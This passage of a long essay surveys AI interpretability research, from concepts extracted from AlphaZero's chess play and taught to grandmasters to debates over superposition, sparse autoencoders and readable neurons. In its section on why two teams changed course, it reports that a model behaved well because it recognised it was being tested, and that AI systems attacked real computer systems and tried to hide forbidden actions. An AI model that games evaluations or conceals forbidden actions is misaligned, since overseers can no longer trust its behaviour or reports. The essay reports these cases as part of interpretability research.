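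For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they published, students learned much more from the prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set brought a student to a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But training on prototypes also improved play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so the students were evidently learning more than one narrow concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

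The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the main directions of activity in human games, then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

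A vector passes the novelty test if human games, as AlphaZero encodes them, express it less well than AlphaZero's own games do. Human players may still have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to old ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, and may be new only in where and how it applies.

### Testing the grandmasters

Four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

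| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if the player had answered 7 out of 16 correctly. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%.

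Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if scores changed by whole puzzles in this pattern, it would be at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

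The cause of the improvement is also unclear because the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared prototypes with random positions when they taught the networks, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The players may have learned to expect strange moves in general, or just got used to the format. Schut and colleagues raise the first possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, one set could still have been easier.

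Experience with the board game Go suggests that the chess grandmasters might have benefited from any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves. In 2016, AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, astonished commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. According to research cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human Go players have since improved by abandoning traditional strategies. They could do this by studying AlphaGo's moves, without anyone extracting concepts from its network.

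### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One puzzle shows how a concept can be hard to name even when each move makes sense. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring pieces into play and control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3.

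The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn has advanced one square to h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the standard values, White loses nine points and gains only six. Players who sacrifice a queen usually do so to win quickly, but here White just continues to bring out pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

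The plan combines two ideas that are easy to describe and that players already knew, provoking a weakness and making a sacrifice. The unfamiliar part was using a small weakness to justify such a large sacrifice for a long-term advantage.

The same concept vector also selected a very different position, in which White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn beside its own king. The grandmaster missed the queen move too, but afterwards could explain that it stopped a Black knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared the sacrifice, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

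It is much harder to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That could describe much of good chess, and they admit that the exact connection may not be clear. They also compared the vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which help to characterize the concept but don't define it.

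The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four new ones afterwards. If that reflects real learning, the grandmaster picked up a distinction that neither player nor researchers could state precisely. Hewitt and colleagues place AlphaZero's concepts in this category of unfamiliar concepts that people can learn with effort. Learning the concept doesn't yet make AlphaZero legible, because nobody can use the description to predict how changing this part of the network would affect its play.

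Schut and colleagues suspect that experts have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions. AlphaZero did not learn such expectations from humans. It puts less weight on the value of the pieces than experts do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

### Concepts the method would miss

The study offers fairly good evidence that AlphaZero's play contains patterns that are rare in grandmasters' games, and some evidence that experts can learn a few of them. It can't show that people could learn all of them, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that one player or program could teach another. A distinction that no student could learn from examples would therefore never have reached the grandmasters. They also considered only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can represent, and assumed that a single concept explains each plan.

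Many of the concepts in the discarded 97.6% may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, and Schut and colleagues didn't try to teach them to people. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the concepts people can't understand.

Some untranslatable concepts could have passed the filter, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture as its teacher, and it might learn things that no person can. In the human study, players would have shown no improvement on such a concept. Five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement, but four puzzles before and four after are too few to distinguish an unlearnable concept from a difficult set of puzzles. The players also had limited time and couldn't try out alternative moves against AlphaZero, so their failure to learn a concept would be weak evidence that they can't learn it.

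### Other chess networks

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the concept vectors to a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). In the early layers, their best methods detected these concepts with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

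The results don't support such a strong conclusion. A human concept can become harder to detect without an alien concept replacing it, because the later layers select a move and may drop information about the board that is no longer needed. The tests may also have had too few examples, since the most flexible of the three methods, which could use the activity at every part of the input, did much worse than the simpler ones. For knight outposts it reached 62%, compared with 84% for the concept vectors.

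Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Concept vectors fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate there, with accuracy for knight outposts falling from 84% to 72%. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the vectors could also lose accuracy if the network still represents the concept in Chess960 in a slightly different way.

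Other researchers have found more in chess networks that people can understand. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. They replaced its layers with simpler substitutes in which only a few features are active at a time. In a case study, they traced pathways that correspond to recognisable tactical considerations and used interventions to check them. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to the network Maia-3. Many of its features respond to standard tactics, such as forks (one piece attacking two others at once), and are most active on the squares involved. Human concepts are less surprising there than in AlphaZero, though, because the Maia networks learn to imitate human players.

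Even a readable algorithm inside a network may not determine what the network does. Earlier researchers had found that Leela's network looks ahead to future moves, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override the result of that lookahead. Researchers who studied AlphaZero in another board game, Hex, tried to connect what a network represents to how it plays. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), they found human concepts with probes much like those of McGrath and colleagues, and also tested whether the program's play reflected those concepts.

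## Neurons and learned features as the parts of a network

Schut and colleagues represented each of AlphaZero's concepts as a weighted sum of many neurons rather than looking for one neuron per concept. Biologists can identify parts more easily, because anyone who breaks open a cell will find ribosomes, which are much the same from cell to cell. A network also has ready-made units, its neurons, but around 2020 many researchers began to doubt that these were the working parts, and some later trained extra networks to find better ones. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped produce the original evidence argued that the field had misread it.

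### Neurons with more than one job

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks do this, and Gurnee and colleagues call them monosemantic. They call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. The boundary depends on what someone counts as one feature. A neuron that responds to both French nouns and French verbs could be detecting two features, or just one, French.

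Neurons are still a sensible place to start. Each one applies a non-linear function to the weighted sum of its own inputs, which gives it a separate role in the calculation. The residual stream has no such units. You could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to compensate, and get essentially the same outputs, so there is little reason for any one coordinate to mean something.

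In the early layers of the language models they studied, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. A few of these neurons together could pick out "social security", though none did so alone. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a broader property, such as whether the text was Python code. In larger models, some features gained a neuron of their own and others split into finer features, while many didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues said that nobody could yet show conclusively that a neuron was monosemantic, because that would require ruling out every other input that might activate it.

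### Room for extra features

The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons as a way to save space. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, 120° from the other two:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each component of the activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products and turns a negative total into zero. If only the first feature is active, the activity is (1, 0), and the totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The later neurons therefore output 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

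If the first two features are active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are recovered at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer's activity is zero. The scheme works only when features are rarely active together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with two of them.

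Larger layers have room for far more features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so features that use them interfere only slightly. The space can hold many more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations. The simplest is that the network has enough dimensions for its features but represents them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. In Whittington and Dorrell's mixed code, for example, one neuron carried the sum of two quantities and another carried their difference. A network may also represent features non-linearly, or combine parts without having a separate feature for each combination.

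### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, the features exist but lie along unknown directions. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used on an image classifier, searches for these directions. It takes the activity of one layer, a list of numbers a, and turns it into a longer list z with most entries at zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

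z = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are lists of constants. Training adjusts them to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity â, and the second is a penalty for every active entry. Each entry of z is paired with a direction in the layer, and researchers call this pair a learned feature. A variant called TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and drops the rest.

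In the example with three features, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃. It would turn the activity (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), meaning that only the second feature is active. It would then rebuild the activity exactly from those entries. With a language model, a researcher would then read the passages that activate each entry most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

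The penalty on active entries is a formal constraint, in Green and Jones's sense. Researchers impose it because they expect few features to be active at once, and it helps only if they are right. Crick's comma-free rule was also a formal constraint, and cells turned out not to follow it.

Even a good guess about sparsity does not recover every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds the activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The sparsity penalty can even favour merging them. Two perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1, have a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activity with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.4.

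Autoencoders also rebuild a network's activity imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's version of its residual stream replaces the original at one layer. The altered model usually predicted the next token only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relied on extrapolating from a general trend, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right trend is hard to find for a given model. Even if the estimate is off, an explanation in terms of learned features doesn't cover whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

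Finding the features would not reveal how they are connected either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which is too narrow to keep all their signals separate. Two features may therefore have a strong connection that the model never uses, or that slightly harms it. Turner and colleagues had seen this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They hope to identify such connections by their effect on the model's output and remove them, and have started with a one-layer transformer.

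### Different features from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. They found similar differences across three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. The older design, which penalizes active features, was more stable than TopK, then the state of the art.

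This result has several possible explanations. The model may have one true list of features much longer than 131,000, so each run finds a different part of it. Two runs may also divide the same content differently, so that one learns a single feature for dogs while the other learns separate features for poodles and terriers. Or there may be no single correct list. The 30% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does mean that the output of a single run shouldn't be treated as the definitive list of the network's parts.

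Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Two decompositions can both be useful, just as a sailor can give a ship's position by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a lighthouse. The sailor can convert one into the other exactly, but researchers have no such rule for two lists of learned features. If the lists lead to different predictions about the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong.

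Sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods, as Chris Potts of Stanford University notes in *Methodological disaster zone*.

### A case for reading the neurons directly

Nick Cammarata once shared the view that neurons were too tangled to interpret. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of the same shape.

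The essay's working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The most striking evidence comes from the last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help deep layers learn. In a network with these changes but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

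Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the essay, the small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular kinds in the larger versions. Superposition predicts instead that a small network will pack unrelated things together. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same kind of splitting in some features of language models.

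If the InceptionV1 result holds up, it is a strong example of a training constraint that affects legibility. But nobody used the architecture to predict what the neurons would do. The engineers wanted the network to learn better, and the readable neurons were a side effect.

The essay contrasts recent results on language models with two from 2023. Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at the AI company OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

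The new estimates concern Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and count the "poles" of its neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two quantities:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the activity that the neuron reads, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

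These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7% because the models and methods of judging differ. Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner, since a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two poles with one job each. The 90% depends on how far into the weak activations the judge looks. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to campaign hats and people connected with him. The essay calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating the score as precise.

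### Branches that explain a mixture

Cammarata attributes many neurons that still look polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, like a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron, and not its history, might find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

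The two accounts differ over why things share a neuron. In superposition, the network puts unrelated things together because they don't interfere with each other, and many other combinations would have worked almost as well. The combination therefore reveals little, and researchers have to separate its parts before they can study anything. In recursive generalization, each addition is close to something the neuron already does, so the combination is informative.

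Crick said that the frozen accident theory was too accommodating, and recursive generalization may be too, because someone can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata partly addressed this risk by retraining the original InceptionV1 and following its least readable neurons as they grew. Each time, Cammarata found that they spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory", but someone still had to judge what was reasonable. A stricter test would mix the real combinations with random ones and ask blinded judges to pick out the real ones.

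### What Goodfire measured

Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked whether the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, can serve as the parts of an explanation. The answer depends on how many neurons are involved at any moment, how simple their roles are and how predictable they are.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. An independent reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), explains that the model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. The test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and did not alter one further expert that is always on. The 2.9% rise may also matter more than it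 seems because, as Bushnaq pointed out, a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing power.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Modes are a better guide to a neuron's role than a list of the texts that activate it, because texts that look unrelated may trigger the same calculation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

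Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and described each one in ordinary language. The researchers gave each description to another model, the judge, which had to predict the neuron's behaviour from it.

- **Detection.** The judge had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with the judge's guesses, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
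- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. A judge who knows only that a neuron relates to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, even if the neuron responds to something much narrower. The simulation is more convincing because it comes close to meeting the definition of legibility, which requires a description accurate enough to predict what an intervention will do. The simulation applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

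All three tests examine one neuron at a time. Each transistor in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor is easy to describe, but that description doesn't explain how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. Tigges and colleagues also trace connections, which helps with this problem, but a list of readable neurons doesn't explain how the network works as a whole.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make checks by outsiders more valuable, though they don't count against the measurements.

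### Replies from outside the company

The first such check covers the sparsity result. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The share also fell with size in the three other families that don't use experts. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

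So the amount to explain grows with the model, but more slowly than the number of neurons. This is roughly what Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask of a good explanation, though it is less encouraging for anyone who hoped that a large model would use only a few neurons at a time.

Other researchers objected to the essay's broader message, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand under 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

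Hilton and Cammarata may be talking about different things. Knowing the main function of most of a network's parts may not be enough to understand the network, just as a person can know the main meaning of 90% of the words in a foreign dictionary and still follow almost none of a conversation.

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a different argument for a view close to Cammarata's. She argues that a model that uses most of its capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. If it did both, the interference would create too much noise, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The residual stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. Linsefors adds that one method of splitting a network's weights into components finds fewer active components than there are neurons,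 which is the opposite of what one would expect from superposition. That method also comes from Goodfire, so this evidence is not fully independent.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic, while Linsefors and Cammarata think this is mostly wrong, but Linsefors and Turner's team agree that signals overlap in the residual stream. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a researcher examining the weights between two neurons could still find a connection that does nothing useful.

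### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, deliberately leaving out the usual correction for chance matches. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because a scan contains so many places that some will match by luck. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones.

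In one study, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 film reviews through it. Many patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive. With 200 such comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would pass by chance. A probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, even though the network was untrained.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes chance correlations, but not every misleading result. A random network still passes on information about its input, and positive reviews contain different words from negative ones, so a probe can find a real signal that the network doesn't use. Méloux and colleagues cite similar failures for most popular methods. For instance, sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights find features that look interpretable.

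Their remedy is to run the same method on a suitable comparison network and report only what goes beyond it. The comparison network might have entirely random weights, a single random block, or only part of the training. In their study of what neurons compute, Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline to test whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Testing whether the agents would write a convincing description of anything they were given requires a network with random weights.

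Méloux and colleagues see a deeper problem: several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. One cause is redundancy. Suppose an output turns on if either part A or part B is active, and both are always active together. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour will find only A or only B, depending on where it starts. A researcher who removes one part at a time will see no effect and conclude that neither matters. Only someone who removes both at once will discover the redundancy. Real language models behave like this when one pathway makes up for the loss of another, and exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour.

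The other cause is that too many explanations fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest restricting the explanations researchers accept, for example to small ones. Chemistry similarly limited the structures Watson and Crick could propose, but they had independent reasons to trust those limits, and nobody has such reasons to believe that the true explanation of a network is small.

Méloux and colleagues therefore give up on finding one true algorithm inside a network. They treat an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network, and judge it by how well it can be used to answer a stated set of questions about what the network would do, including under interventions. Researchers with different questions may then legitimately identify different parts. This view fits Paulo and Belrose's advice, but an explanation still fails if it gives wrong answers to the stated questions.

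### Why two teams changed course

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. The first was Google DeepMind's, which explained its decision in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that grand goals such as nearly complete reverse engineering "still feel far out of reach", but that the partial understanding it had gained was already useful. It did not rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with time, and it did not ask others to stop.

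Part of the reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they expected a classifier built from a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They also got poor results when they used the features to try to make a model forget something. Autoencoders did help them discover things they weren't looking for.

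The team now measures its progress with practical tasks. It takes as its example a case from Anthropic, where tests had unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) stressed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple step had worked better than more complex methods. Like Olds and Milner with their electrodes, the researchers could predict and control something important without a list of the system's parts.

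One commenter objected that this approach would discourage the most important discoveries. The commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would change the world, and would have done badly if they had pursued only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. The first reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency, so they are weak evidence about whether a full decomposition is possible. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so relying on what they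 write is riskier. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does basic research, but now describes models at several levels of abstraction.

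## Language-model distinctions that have no human name

Whichever parts of a network researchers study, they have to say what each one does. If a description fails, they may only need a better one, but the part could also be tracking a distinction for which people have no concept. Pierucci and colleagues argue that large language models may use such distinctions, and that researchers could locate, measure and alter one without knowing what it means.

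This claim goes further than most talk of "alien" AI. A model might outperform people, pursue goals they dislike or propose theories they would never have thought of, and people could still describe all of this in ordinary terms. Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately interpret. The remainder is

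X = M \ H

and they call its members xeno-representations. Membership depends on the concepts available to people, so a distinction could leave X if someone developed a suitable concept. Alien concepts, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them, stay untranslatable whatever anyone does.

### Locating a part without interpreting it

Researchers usually locate a feature and name it in the same study, but the two achievements are separate. They might know exactly where a feature is, which texts activate it and how the model's choices change without it, and still have no idea what the texts have in common. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that meet three conditions:

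1. Researchers can find the structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

The effect of an intervention doesn't have to make sense to anyone. For example, it could be a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". But researchers have to measure the effect consistently, compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size, and confirm it on new data.

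Many learned features would have trouble meeting the first condition, because a second autoencoder trained on the same model often fails to find them again, as Paulo and Belrose showed. The third condition is too easy to meet. For example, the sum of the directions for Paris and for Python code is easy to locate again, has larger and more specific effects than a random direction, and has no good one-line description, yet it only combines two familiar concepts. To rule out such mixtures, researchers would have to show that a candidate's effects don't follow from the effects of parts that people can name.

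### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a model has more possible distinctions than people can describe.

1. A description is a finite string of symbols. Someone could list all such strings, starting with the shortest, so they are countable.
2. If activations are real numbers, a model has infinitely many possible internal states. A property is any set of these states, such as all those in which a certain feature is active.
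3. No list can contain every property. Given a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, choose a different state for each entry, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Now define a property D that includes zₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. D differs from every property on the list.
4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The proof is correct, but it applies equally to the voltage of one nerve cell or the temperature of a cup of tea. Brains have indescribable properties in the same sense, so the argument gives no reason to think that networks are harder to understand than living things.

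The argument also doesn't show that a model uses any of these properties. Almost all of them are arbitrary collections of states, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a trained model represents. The argument concerns the wrong set, because for any structure that passes their test, the instructions for locating it are already a finite description. A xeno-representation lacks a description that tells people what it means, and counting strings can't show whether such a description exists.

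Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it, so the difficulty is the length of the description. Ten on–off switches have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, enough for fewer than one property in 16 million. People can still understand ten switches, because the properties that matter to them have short descriptions. Whether they can understand a network depends on how long a description its actual workings need.

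### Weights without a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that a description of how a trained network works may have to be very long. Students can understand the code that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects, which can take fewer than 100 lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain that briefly how it tells a cat from a dog.

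Their explanation is that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, much of which follows no simple rule. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. They know as much about thousands of other things. Games also differ in whether a few rules are enough to play them well. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have written many books about Go without reducing expert play to a short list of rules.

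Lillicrap and Kording apply the argument to brains as well. A human genome holds at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant, and cells use a limited range of chemical signals. These limits keep the mechanisms of learning fairly simple, but they do not simplify what an animal has learned. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn. If they are right, physical constraints make biology understandable mainly where the information comes from the organism rather than its experience.

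Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. But they allow that someone may find a compact language for describing trained networks, which engineers could use to write a good image classifier directly instead of training one. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

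However, a description can be long without containing anything strange. A reader can understand any sentence in an encyclopedia, even though the whole can't be reduced to a page. The argument makes a complete account of a large network seem unlikely, but it gives no reason to expect distinctions that people can't grasp.

### Searching with human labels

Neural networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet nearly all the features researchers report finding in them match concepts people already have a word for, such as sentiment, location, truth and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why, in such a large universe, nobody has seen any aliens.

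The methods used to study neural networks may favor features that people can name. A probe needs examples that someone has labelled. Network Dissection compares neurons with a fixed list of visual concepts, and researchers who look for a model's personality traits begin by describing a trait in words. Even sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, are usually valued for the features that people can name. The published findings are therefore a poor guide to how common nameable features are.

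This argument is better than the one about counting, and McGrath and colleagues' chess research supports it, because their probes could find only the concepts they tested for. But while a biased search can explain why nobody would have noticed xeno-representations, it is not evidence that any exist.

There is also good reason to expect language models to have many familiar concepts. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, and companies then train them further on people's instructions and preferences. A model that predicts what people write will do better if it tracks the distinctions they make. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce substantial overlap with human concepts.

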